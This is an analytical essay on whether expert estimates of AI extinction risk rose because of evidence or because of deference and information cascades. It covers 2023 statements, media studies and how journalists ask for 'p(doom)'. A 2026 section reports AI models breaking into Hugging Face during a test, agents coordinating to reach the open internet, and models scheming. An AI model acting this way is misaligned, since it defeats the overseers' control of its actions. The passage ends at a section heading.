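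Counting the same opinion repeatedly also gives the first speakers too much influence. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a model by the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin in which everyone announces an exact belief and assumes that each earlier speaker relied only on their own information. Suppose that each person's signal is right 70% of the time, and that Ann's is favourable while Bob's, Carol's and Dan's are unfavourable. Ann says 70%. Bob's signal cancels hers, so he says 50%. Carol takes Bob's 50% to mean that he had no information, so she sets her own signal against Ann's and also says 50%. Dan does the same. The three unfavourable signals have together cancelled only Ann's, when the correct estimate is about 16%. If the favourable signal had come last, the same method would have led Dan to say less than 1%. If the sequence continued, the tenth speaker would count Ann's signal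 256 times.

Stating exact probabilities therefore protects a group from error only if people allow for what earlier speakers had heard. A cascade is easy to break when people understand that others are copying. In the model, however, people who mistake copies for independent judgements grow more and more certain, and modest counter-evidence may then do little to change their minds. A belief that persisted after 2023 could therefore have begun with good evidence or with this mistake.

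Experiments suggest that people often count the same evidence more than once when it reaches them through several sources. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) cites a study by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann in which many participants neglected the overlap between sources even in simple settings. Correcting for overlap can require subtraction. If two colleagues have both heard Ann and then formed their own estimates, a listener should add up the evidence behind both estimates and subtract Ann's once, because both include it. In an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker, many participants adjusted sensibly for overlap when they could all see everyone who had gone before them, but hardly anyone made the subtraction in a more complicated network. The evidence is mixed, however. A paper co-authored by the philosopher Ophelia Deroy contrasts one study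 in which people gave less weight to overlapping opinions with another in which they failed to.

A famous scientist's change of mind is particularly difficult to judge because it is real evidence. The scientist understands the technology, and publicly abandoning an old position can be embarrassing. Bikhchandani and colleagues use a restaurant example to explain why going against others can be a sign of knowledge. If two tourists go in and a third person refuses, the third may well be a local who knows the food is bad, so the next passer-by should follow them. Likewise, a scientist who breaks with most colleagues provides more information than one who joins them.

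But this evidence counts only once, however many people repeat it. It also counts for less if the listener has already seen what changed the scientist's mind. If someone raised their p(doom) after using GPT-4 and then hears that GPT-4 alarmed a great scientist, they learn only that an expert interprets the same facts similarly.

Agreement among specialists deserves still less weight because people choose their specialism partly for what they already believe. A commenter on Clarke's post, under the name Emrik, pointed out that about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. Similarly, few people would devote a career to preventing an AI catastrophe if they thought it impossible. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, described what he called anti-deference. If a community distrusts a sceptic such as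 Gary Marcus, his doubts may make its members more confident that advanced AI is near. Social influence can therefore push estimates apart as well as together, so a wide spread doesn't show that people reached their views independently.

### Independent impressions

Members of these forums try to prevent double counting by keeping track of their independent impressions. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* contrasts these with "all-things-considered" beliefs, which allow for deference. A person forming an independent impression may use a colleague's arguments, but not the fact that the colleague holds a view. Yudkowsky suggested the name on the blog Overcoming Bias.

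Suppose a famous scientist has a p(doom) of 50%, and four other researchers would each say 10% on their own reasoning. Each of the four gives the scientist's opinion as much weight as their own, which is reasonable if the scientist knows more, and announces 30%. A journalist who averages the five public numbers gets 34%, while the average of the independent estimates is 18%. The scientist's opinion has three fifths of the weight in the journalist's average instead of one fifth, because it also has half the weight in each of the other four numbers. The published numbers alone would not reveal this. If the four had said "10% on my own reasoning, 30% after listening to others", the journalist could have averaged their 10% estimates with the scientist's 50%.

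The adjusted estimate is still the better guide for a person's own decisions because it uses more information, but the independent one is more useful to people who want to combine it with other estimates. A forecaster commenting on *Broad timelines*, an EA Forum post, usually states probabilities close to their independent view "to avoid deference cascades". After deferring, the forecaster expects advanced AI somewhat later and is less certain of the date, but gives very short timelines a higher probability.

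The forecaster also found the two estimates hard to separate because both came from talking to many people. According to the EA Forum, the economist Robin Hanson raised a similar objection in 2009. He asked whether a fact he had just looked up in an encyclopedia was his own impression or somebody else's belief, and suggested that there were many degrees in between. Emrik went further, arguing that people who hear a technical argument from someone they admire may think the argument persuaded them when they are using it as an excuse to defer. If so, a scientist who gives detailed reasons for alarm in an interview may still be deferring to a colleague.

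A practical test is to ask people what would change their minds. *Dangers of deference* argues that an opinion taken from someone else comes without the details that produced it, so the person who adopts it can't revise it properly when the facts change. Someone who worked out a p(doom) of 20% should be able to say which discovery would halve it, while someone who took the number from another person may only be able to say whose opinion they would wait for.

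### Which records would be decisive

The best evidence would be a set of dated, private p(doom) estimates from the same people, made before ChatGPT, after they first used GPT-4, and after the main public statements, with the definition and time span held fixed. Each time, they would have given both an independent impression and a view adjusted for other people's opinions, and recorded whose opinions they had heard. If most independent impressions rose before the people giving them knew that anyone famous was worried, that would strongly support the evidence-driven account. A rise in only the adjusted views, and only after a prominent announcement, would strongly support the cascade account.

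Parts of such a record exist. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports on two questions sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, a year and a half before ChatGPT. This provides a baseline for people already in the field, but much of the surprise in 2023 came from people outside it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, collected estimates of the chance of human extinction between 2023 and 2100. A commenter on *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told* noted that a few participants had answered exactly zero. If they meant this literally, no evidence could raise their estimates, because evidence multiplies the odds and zero times anything is zero. They probably meant "very low", but if one of them later answered 1%, the change could not be interpreted as a response to evidence of a particular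 strength.

Records of who had seen whose view are much scarcer. The Center for AI Safety's correspondence with signatories might show the order in which people agreed and which names they had seen by then. That would help test whether seeing early names led others to sign, though it would not show what anyone believed beforehand.

Researchers can still measure how strongly people defer. Another commenter on Clarke's post proposed asking people for a probability, showing them an expert's or a layperson's estimate, and asking again. Experimenters could randomly assign the estimates and compare how much people changed their answers with how much they should have under the rules of probability. They would learn how far a famous name moves people now, but almost everyone in the field has already heard what Hinton thinks.

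## The order of model releases, news coverage and statements

Few people recorded their private estimates in 2023, but the dates of the public events are well known and can rule out some explanations. Someone who spoke before a model's release cannot have been reacting to it, unless they had seen the model early, and anyone who spoke months later had heard much else by then. The table counts the days from the releases of ChatGPT (30 November 2022) and GPT-4 (14 March 2023) to the events around them. A minus sign means the event came before GPT-4.

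| Event | Date in 2023 | Days after ChatGPT | Days after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft presents the Bing chatbot | 7 February | 69 | −35 |
| Ezra Klein's column in the New York Times | 12 March | 102 | −2 |
| Date printed on the pause letter | 22 March | 112 | 8 |
| Yuval Noah Harari's essay in the New York Times | 24 March | 114 | 10 |
| Pause letter reaches the public; Yudkowsky's article in Time | 29 March | 119 | 15 |
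| Hinton announces that he has left Google | 1 May | 152 | 48 |
| Altman testifies to the Senate | 16 May | 167 | 63 |
| Extinction statement | 30 May | 181 | 77 |

Klein's column appeared two days before GPT-4's release, so it could not have been a response to the release. He may have been reacting to ChatGPT, to the Bing chatbot or to what researchers had told him. According to *Setting the AI Agenda*, Klein and the historian Yuval Noah Harari claimed in separate articles that a critical mass of AI experts saw a possible threat to humanity's existence. The paper describes both articles as part of the attention that followed the pause letter, although the dates in its footnotes put both before 29 March.

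Yudkowsky's article appeared on the same day as the letter it criticised, so he must have known the letter's contents beforehand. He was clearly responding to the letter, but he had long held the view he expressed.

Hinton's announcement and the extinction statement came 48 and 77 days after GPT-4. Either could still have been a response to it, since a scientist may want weeks to think before leaving a job and an organiser needs time to collect 350 names. But OpenAI released no stronger model in those 77 days, while the public heard about the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the Senate hearing. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the extinction statement's preamble, which mentioned no new model and gave as its background that people were "increasingly discussing" the risks of AI. This suggests that the organisers were responding at least partly to the public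 conversation, though any signatory may have signed because of GPT-4.

Four days before the statement, Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) described concerns about existential risk as "becoming harder to ignore". It cited evidence including a 2022 survey of AI researchers and Hinton's departure from Google. The survey was not new evidence, and Hinton's departure was itself an earlier warning. However, Hinton had pointed to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 model, so readers who learned of his alarm also learned something about its cause.

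### When the pause letter began

FLI may have started its campaign before GPT-4 came out. In *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) reported that FLI personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry and had their signatures "weeks before the letter was published". If this is right, many well-known signatories may have signed before they could use GPT-4.

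Whether FLI had the signatures before GPT-4's release on 14 March depends on which publication date is used. Struckman and Kupiec used 22 March, the date on the letter. Two weeks before that is 8 March, six days before the release. But the letter became public on 29 March. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted a link to it at 04:04 that day, and Fortune (2023) wrote on 30 March that it had come out "yesterday". Two weeks before 29 March is 15 March, the day after the release. If "weeks" meant three or more, FLI had the signatures before the release whichever date is used.

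The published letter names GPT-4 and cites OpenAI's report on it, both released on 14 March, so FLI cannot have finished the text before then. FLI was still making changes late in the drafting. WIRED corrected its article *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* on the evening of 29 March because an earlier draft of the letter contained an error. Some early signatories may therefore have agreed to a draft that differed from the published letter.

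Struckman and Kupiec may also have been imprecise. Their paper was not peer reviewed and gives no date for FLI's first approach. It reports more than 50,000 signatures within two months, nearly double FLI's own count in early May. But they spoke with 21 signatories, who would have known when FLI contacted them. The early start is plausible, but confirming it would require a dated email.

If FLI did start that early, the release of GPT-4 cannot have been the original reason for the campaign, although ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot could have been. In that case, the first signatories were answering a private invitation and cannot have been copying the published list of names, which did not exist yet. A public cascade had therefore not started, although some copying could have begun in private if FLI told them who else had signed.

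People who signed on or after 29 March could both try GPT-4 and see who else was signing. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Murray (2023) that he signed "on the first day". He also thought that systems like GPT-4 were rapidly approaching the human ability to handle many different tasks. When he signed, he had had two weeks to try GPT-4 and could see that more than a thousand other people were signing.

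Peter Stone of the University of Texas signed the letter but told WIRED that he was not personally worried about existential dangers. He was concerned about the speed of the releases. OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT with GPT-4 104 days after launching it, and he objected that people had barely had time to explore its uses and misuses. That interval is evidence of how fast companies are moving, even for someone who has tested neither model.

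Another signatory, Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked FLI to remove his name the day after he signed, while scientists were arguing over what the letter should have demanded. No important model came out in that time. He may have heard a better argument, noticed that colleagues disapproved or simply had second thoughts, and the dates are consistent with all three.

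Some people had also seen GPT-4 months before the public did. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told WIRED that the company worked on the model's safety for more than six months after training it. OpenAI employees therefore had a trained GPT-4 by about mid-September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Altman testified 63 days after GPT-4's public release, but at least eight months after OpenAI finished training it. His testimony could have reflected what he had learned from GPT-4, but that evidence was no longer new to him.

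### News coverage before and after ChatGPT

Newspapers paid much more attention to AI after ChatGPT's release and reported more warnings. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after the release. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842, a little more than sixfold, although the abstract calls the increase tenfold.

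The themes the researchers' software detected are "semantic frames", types of situation that particular words bring to mind. For example, in a sentence about artists warning against AI images, the verb indicates a warning, with the artists as its speaker and the images as its topic. Warnings' share of all frames roughly tripled after ChatGPT's release, and the share of one frame for risky situations rose 1.87 times. Danger-related frames as a whole grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames.

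A warning in this sense is nearly always some form of the word "warn". A journalist who writes that experts have warned of extinction adds to the count, even if neither the journalist nor the experts have learned anything new about AI. The increase in warnings therefore partly reflects statements like the pause letter, so it is not independent evidence of what caused those statements.

Two people also read 400 sentences that contained danger-related frames, half from before the release and half from after. One classed AI as the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other did so in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. The share about vague or very broad threats roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one reader and from 16% to 30.5% for the other.

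The study compares two halves, the second of which runs from the release of ChatGPT to the day after the extinction statement. That half includes GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure, and the comparison cannot show whether the share of warnings tripled in December or in May. The researchers did not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language.

Stewart's *How popular is ChatGPT?* (2023) used Google search data to show that public attention to AI was already much higher by 23 February, almost three weeks before GPT-4's release. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Searches Rocket to the Highest Point in History* (2023), citing the firm Digital Adoption, reported that monthly searches for "AI" rose from 7.9 million in January 2022 to 17 million in January 2023 and 42 million in May 2023, the highest figure since 2004.

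The first doubling happened before the Bing chatbot, GPT-4 or either collective statement, so none of them can explain it. The increase from January to May could be due to any of them. Monthly totals cannot separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of the pause letter, since both came out in March. Searches for "AI" may also reflect a wish for help with an essay rather than interest in risk. Weekly counts of searches and articles about extinction could show whether interest rose in the 15 days before the letter became public or only afterwards. The pattern might still be mixed, since *Setting the AI Agenda* cites work by Xian and colleagues in which coverage rose around both major AI breakthroughs and policy debates.

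### The share of coverage about extinction

Extinction and loss of control remained a small part of the news about AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, 2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the 16,312 that reported harms or risks and to categorize those harms and risks.

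Of the articles that reported harms, 50.6% mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks, such as loss of privacy. Only 7.24% mentioned existential risks. That was roughly 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of all those the team collected.

The share varied by region and by the politics of the outlet. Existential risks appeared in 9.0% of the European articles about harms and 6.7% of the North American ones, with the lowest share in Africa. Across all regions, the share was 9.1% for outlets that an independent rating service placed on the right and 6.8% for those on the left. These numbers are rough because the model sorted articles imperfectly. Compared with the team's own sorting, it averaged only 0.60 across all categories on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. It was better at finding existential risks than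 some other categories, but it may have counted some articles as existential risk that belonged elsewhere.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compares 12,385 articles from six countries. It groups extinction with other risks from unsafe or faulty AI systems, and about 20% of the American articles mentioned a risk in this group. Right-leaning American outlets tended to write about humanity losing control or dying out, while left-leaning ones tended to write about failings such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards. The researchers illustrated this difference with quotations but did not count each kind of article.

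Outlets on the left and right had access to the same models on the same days. If they covered extinction to different extents, the releases alone cannot explain the difference, and editors' choices probably contributed. Their audiences could have formed different impressions of how worried scientists were, even if every outlet quoted its sources accurately. Neither study divides its results by date, so they do not show whether extinction took up a larger share of the news in spring 2023 than before.

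### Why dates alone cannot decide

In the 79 days from Klein's column to the extinction statement, the longest gap between events in the table is 33 days. Anyone who took a few weeks to form and voice an opinion would have lived through several events that could have caused it. A researcher who first warned of extinction on 5 April did so 22 days after GPT-4 came out, but also seven days after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article.

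A new model can also cause news coverage and sincere changes of mind separately. One researcher might ignore the news and spend three weeks testing GPT-4, while another might only read that famous colleagues were worried. Both could give the same warning on the same day. In both cases the warning would follow the coverage, which followed the release, but the coverage would have influenced only the second researcher.

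Many people probably responded to both the evidence and the media attention, because they learned what GPT-4 could do from news coverage. If a newspaper article reported that the model had done well in academic tests and also quoted an alarmed scientist, even the reader might not know which had influenced them more. Campaigners can make the two influences harder to separate by publishing when reporters are already interested in a new model.

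Unlike most people, OpenAI's employees had early access to GPT-4, so their views could help separate the model's influence from that of other people's statements. If their private p(doom) rose in autumn 2022, the model is the more likely cause. If it stayed level until the pause letter, other people's statements are more likely to have mattered. Private messages or forecasts from that time might show which happened, but the dates of their public statements would not, since employees had good reason to keep quiet about an unreleased product.

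### The order of events in 2026

Concern about human extinction rose again in 2026, this time after documented incidents, which Insider.gr described in a Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. OpenAI and the independent research group METR then published details of how hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had coordinated to reach the open internet.

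The most prominent warnings came after those reports. OpenAI released its Astra model in early September, and an Anthropic researcher resigned the following week with a public warning. Altman told his staff he was open to slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a call to slow AI development, about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

In 2023, the events before the main statements were mostly product launches and other statements. The Bing chatbot had produced text about hacking computers but could not hack anything. In 2026, AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and an outside group had investigated how they did it. People who became more worried that summer could point to a real incident, so it is easier to argue that evidence drove concern in 2026 than in 2023. A break-in during a test is still far from human extinction, so how much it should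 raise p(doom) is debatable.

The later warnings also came close together. The new model, the resignation, Altman's remarks and Amodei's post all came within about two weeks, so some of the later speakers may have been responding to the earlier ones. Earlier evidence had not always caused alarm. According to Insider.gr, people who predicted disaster had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, even though AI models had shown a worrying tendency to scheme. During that time, most public attention had gone to the economic promise and risks of AI.

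In late spring, shortly before the 2026 incidents, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and experienced forecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity. If it asks the same people the same question again, it can use these answers as a baseline to measure whether their estimates rose after the break-in. To learn whether the incident or the public warnings caused any change, it would also have to ask what they had read.

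## Journalists, podcasts and the question "What is your p(doom)?"

In 2023, journalists and podcast hosts reported warnings about AI and also began asking experts for their p(doom). Some of the best-known estimates are answers to such questions. Whom interviewers ask, and how they ask, affects the numbers the public hears.

### From forum slang to stock question

The first person known to have written "p(doom)" was Tim Tyler, a sceptical programmer who claims to have coined the term in about 2009. In May of that year, in a comment on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, he asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) and suggested that some of them wanted attention. He noted that people listened when the astronomer Martin Rees gave a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*, and wrote, "Doom sells." He was discussing predictions of catastrophe in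 general, but in 2010 he used the term in an argument about AI, advising readers not to get their p(doom) from an organisation that wanted their money to save the world. He meant the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

A LessWrong reader who searched for later uses of "p(doom)" found none until late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a published conversation with MIRI. Yudkowsky, who some people assume invented the term, wants people to stop using it, as the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* explains. A reader called Orthonormal replied that Yudkowsky had himself encouraged the habit with an April Fools' Day post that described humanity's chances as remote. Yudkowsky answered that the April Fools' post was about improving the odds and never gave an absolute number.

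The wider press picked up the term after GPT-4's release. On 12 July 2023 the business magazine Fast Company told readers how to calculate their own p(doom), and ABC News in Australia published an article about the question two days later. "What is your p(doom)?" had become a stock question for people who work on AI by 6 December, when Roose wrote about the term in the New York Times under the headline "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric".

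All three articles came out after the extinction statement, so the fashion for p(doom) can hardly explain why people signed it, but it helps explain why the public heard so many more estimates later in the year. An expert who had privately put the probability at 10% since 2020 might first have said so in autumn 2023 because nobody had asked before.

### How a number loses its definition

A guest who has never worked out a p(doom) will probably give a round figure. A headline writer or list compiler may then copy the figure without the event or time span it refers to. The next interviewer reads it out to another guest and asks for a reaction. The public can get a false impression this way even if nobody misquotes anyone.

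In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who used to lead research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, gave separate estimates for two outcomes. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at roughly 50%, and the chance of human extinction at about 20%. Six days later the Independent ran a headline giving a 50% chance that AI "ends in 'doom'". Readers who took "doom" to mean extinction would have seen a figure two and a half times his actual estimate.

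The ABC article gave some of the reasoning behind Yoshua Bengio's figure of about 20%. He put the chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade at 50%, and the chance that AI or its users would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale at more than 50%. Multiplied together, these come to more than 25%. Bengio also had other inputs, which may have led him to a lower figure, or he may have been rounding. The published "20%" doesn't include the calculation or the ten-year limit.

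Lists can also misstate an estimate's date or meaning. One popular online list gives a p(doom) of 5–50% for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and dates it May 2025, but the figure comes from a question-and-answer session posted in May 2011. A reader using the list to see whether experts had become more worried since GPT-4 would have counted an estimate twelve years older than GPT-4 as a recent one. The same list gives 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky. In the 2022 article it cites, Karnofsky imagined that powerful AI would arrive very soon, and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that case below 10% or above 90%. He was describing which answers he considered overconfident, but the list presents the range between them as his own estimate.

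### Hinton's numbers

Geoffrey Hinton's CBS interview of March 2023 shows how much the question can matter. The journalist, Brook Silva-Braga, raised each of the more alarming ideas himself. He asked whether rapid progress concerned Hinton ("It does a bit") and whether Hinton shared the fear that a system much smarter than people could be dangerous to humanity ("I do a bit"). He then asked for the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity" and whether they could put a number on it, adding that Hinton was free to laugh the question off.

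Hinton laughed and said that the chance was somewhere between 0% and 100%, then added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He went on to say that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't happen, but that the political system needed everybody to be sensible. Shortly before, he had been talking about Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a forum post with a timestamped transcript, responded to news articles that often left out this context. The full exchange suggests that Hinton was more worried about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control. It contains no estimate, since someone who believes 0.1% and someone who believes 40% could both say "not inconceivable". A later essay attributed the phrase to Bengio as well.

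Hinton did give numbers later. About 38 minutes into a recorded question-and-answer session that the research group METR posted in June 2024, he said, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%". He explained that he didn't usually say so because other people thought the risk was lower. He said 10 to 20% was a plausible figure when he took account of "the opinions of everybody I know".

In the terms of the EA Forum, Hinton's independent impression was above 50% and his all-things-considered estimate was 10–20%. Social influence therefore greatly lowered the number he gave in public. If the people he knew averaged 5%, a weighted average would come to 15% only if he gave his own judgement a weight of about a fifth. The remark doesn't show how he formed his own view, which may also owe something to colleagues, and he may have been avoiding an argument as much as respecting other people's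 judgement. But a simple version of the cascade account, in which experts push each other's numbers upwards, doesn't fit Hinton, the most famous of them.

Hinton's public figure is already adjusted for his colleagues' opinions, so averaging it with their numbers counts those opinions twice. This happens with any estimate adjusted in this way, but here it lowers the average instead of raising it.

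| Date | Setting | Hinton's answer | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS interview | "Not inconceivable", no number | AI wiping out humanity | None given |
| June 2024 | METR session | Over 50%, or 10–20% allowing for others | Existential threat | None given |
| Late 2024 | Press reports | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| 2025 | Press reports | 10–20%, "just a wild guess" | AI taking over | None given |
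| September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing all humans | 10 years |

Reporters sometimes treated differences between these answers as changes of mind. In late 2024, the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported an increase from 10% to 10–20%. But Hinton had already said 10–20% that June, while putting his own view above 50%, so there may have been no recent increase. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) dates the 10–20% figure to May 2023, when Hinton left Google. That would make the increase even more doubtful, but Lichtenberg may have attached a later figure to the earlier event, since Hinton had refused to give CBS any number five weeks before he left.

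The number can also stay the same while the claim changes. If the danger were spread evenly over time, a 10–20% chance of extinction in 30 years would mean about a 3.5–7% chance in the first ten. A 10% chance within ten years is therefore a more alarming estimate, although a headline that gave only the percentages would make it look less alarming. The event changed again in 2025, when Hinton told an interviewer that he happened to agree with Elon Musk on a 10–20% chance that AI systems would "take over", as TechSpot reported. A takeover differs from extinction because people could survive it.

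### Selection and anchoring

A programme about AI disaster has good reasons to invite people with strong opinions about it. *Doom Debates*, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, has a regular segment called "What's your P(Doom)?", and at least four of the figures on the popular list (85%, 85%, 12% and 5%) come from it. Shapira also invites sceptics, and once hosted a debate between Max Tegmark, the co-founder of FLI, who said more than 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who said less than 0.1%. But someone who puts the risk at about 3% and rarely thinks about it has little chance of appearing on such a show.

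Lists of estimates also leave out people who refuse to answer. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda told an interviewer that he would not give a number because he was "not particularly confident" in his answer. If uncertain people decline more often than confident ones, the published numbers will make experts seem more confident than they are.

Published figures range from the investor Marc Andreessen's 0% to more than 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If speakers had mainly copied a few famous colleagues, their answers should have clustered around those colleagues' numbers. The wide spread counts somewhat against copying, but shows that look for guests with contrasting views would produce a wide spread even if copying were common.

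Within that range, people strongly prefer round figures. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave 12%, the only single number between 1% and 99% on the list that is not a multiple of five. People could therefore have changed their opinions slightly after GPT-4 without changing the numbers they stated.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just heard, could also make answers more similar. If a host says that Hinton's estimate is 10–20% and asks whether the guest agrees, a guest without a firm view can easily say "about that". The same guest might have said 3% or 40% in reply to an open question. Reporters could reduce the effect by asking for the guest's number before mentioning anyone else's, and by asking what the guest believed a year earlier.

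### Arguments over asking for a number

Yudkowsky's own p(doom) is above 95%, but he thinks people learn little from exchanging such numbers. He would want any estimate to depend on what people do about AI. Someone might have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to panic and stop dangerous projects in time, and an interviewer who heard only the number could not tell them from someone who sees no danger in the projects. Yudkowsky also objects that people with the same number may have entirely different ideas of how AI works, that most have no training in expressing beliefs as probabilities, and that forcing a vague intuition into a number may distort it. He thinks people really exchange these numbers as they would astrological signs, to show what sort of person they are.

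The word "doom" is also ambiguous. Someone who expects AI to kill all but a few thousand people could give a p(doom) close to zero if they take doom to mean extinction.

Listeners also learn little from the answer about how evidence has changed the speaker's mind. A pessimist who goes from 99% to 90% has cut their estimated odds of doom by a factor of 11, while an optimist who goes from 1% to 5% has raised theirs by a factor of about five. An interviewer who asks only for the current number will find the pessimist far more worried and miss that they have recently become more hopeful. Asking what changed the speaker's estimate is a better way to separate evidence from social influence.

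Yudkowsky proposed asking instead for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Other forum members found this no clearer. One asked whether he meant the policy of a regulator, a company or a group of countries bound by a treaty. Another asked whether preventing extinction meant cutting the risk to 50% or to 1%. Several preferred to keep the probability but define it better, for example by asking only about an AI takeover, or by asking separately for the overall chance of disaster and the chance if companies soon built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with present methods. One of them pointed out that the second number may be much too high, because developers will probably use different methods by the time they build superintelligence.

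The best argument for asking for a number is that words are even vaguer. A researcher who calls the risk "high" may mean 2% or 80%, and a climate scientist might use the same word about a danger that would leave most people alive. AI researchers can also seem cheerful in conversation while thinking that everyone will probably die, and a listener may learn this only by asking for their p(doom). Shapira accepts that the answer tells him little, perhaps only whether it is below 10%, above 90% or in between. But he says that more than a third of his guests do not accept that the risk is in the middle range, and that knowing this early makes the rest of the conversation clearer. For instance, Tegmark and Ball's disagreement about policy made more sense to him once he had heard their numbers.

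These benefits are greatest for outsiders, who are also most likely to misunderstand the answer. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, "10%" inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while hardly anyone outside would board a plane with a 10% chance of disaster. Outsiders may still be right to be alarmed, because if a researcher really believes 10%, uncertainty about the figure doesn't make the danger small.

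### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a figure that spread very quickly. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times Australia, reported that Hubinger thought present chatbots posed little danger of extinction. He was worried about superintelligence, for which Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

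The next day Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton whether he believed there was a "greater than 10% chance" of AI killing all humans within a decade. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton said nobody knew how to estimate it, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. When Derbyshire repeated his words back to him, he said "Yes" and she replied "Wow… oh my God," according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*.

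Hinton's answer was not independent of Hubinger's estimate. He had given no number when asked an open question in 2023, but accepted the one offered to him in 2026. Anchoring may have contributed to the change, but so may the intervening three years, in which he had often said 10–20%. He also said only that 10% was reasonable, which someone who privately believed 50% could say too. By 11 September, a Chinese report on the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), had credited Hubinger's estimate to Coxon.

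The same report contains a clearer sign that Hinton had changed his mind. He said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. He didn't explain the change. AI had improved greatly in that time, so new evidence is a plausible reason, but he also remarked that other people expected the danger much sooner.

Other reporters put older estimates next to the new one. Axios listed Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction beside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". International Business Times Australia described Hinton's, Hubinger's and Amodei's figures and Yudkowsky's near-certainty as "different numbers on the same claim", but the estimates were about different events and periods. Readers could reasonably conclude that several prominent people were very worried, but not that four experts had measured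 the same risk and got similar results.

The size of the audience is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days. Lichtenberg compared it with two similar resignation posts. One by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and one by Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in February 2026 had about a million in its first two days. He suggested that growing hostility to data centres had prepared the public for Coxon's message and that an availability cascade then spread it. The July break-in at Hugging Face may also have made people more receptive. Neither Leike's post nor Sharma's led to anything quite like Hubinger's reply, in which a senior employee who was staying at the company put a number on the danger.

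Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while "I hear the same people express fear privately". If he is right, this is preference falsification, and public statements from the companies understate the alarm inside them. We would expect the opposite if people were exaggerating to impress their colleagues. Hubinger's reply supports him, as does a comment by another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as fear marketing before Anthropic's public share sale, but the post admits that the company has no plan for controlling its future product, which would be odd in an advertisement.

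Coxon's evidence is still second-hand. He did not name the people he had heard, and colleagues who shared his fears were probably more likely to confide in him. Private conversations also have social pressures, and an employee who isn't frightened may keep quiet about it at a company where most people say they are.

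## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

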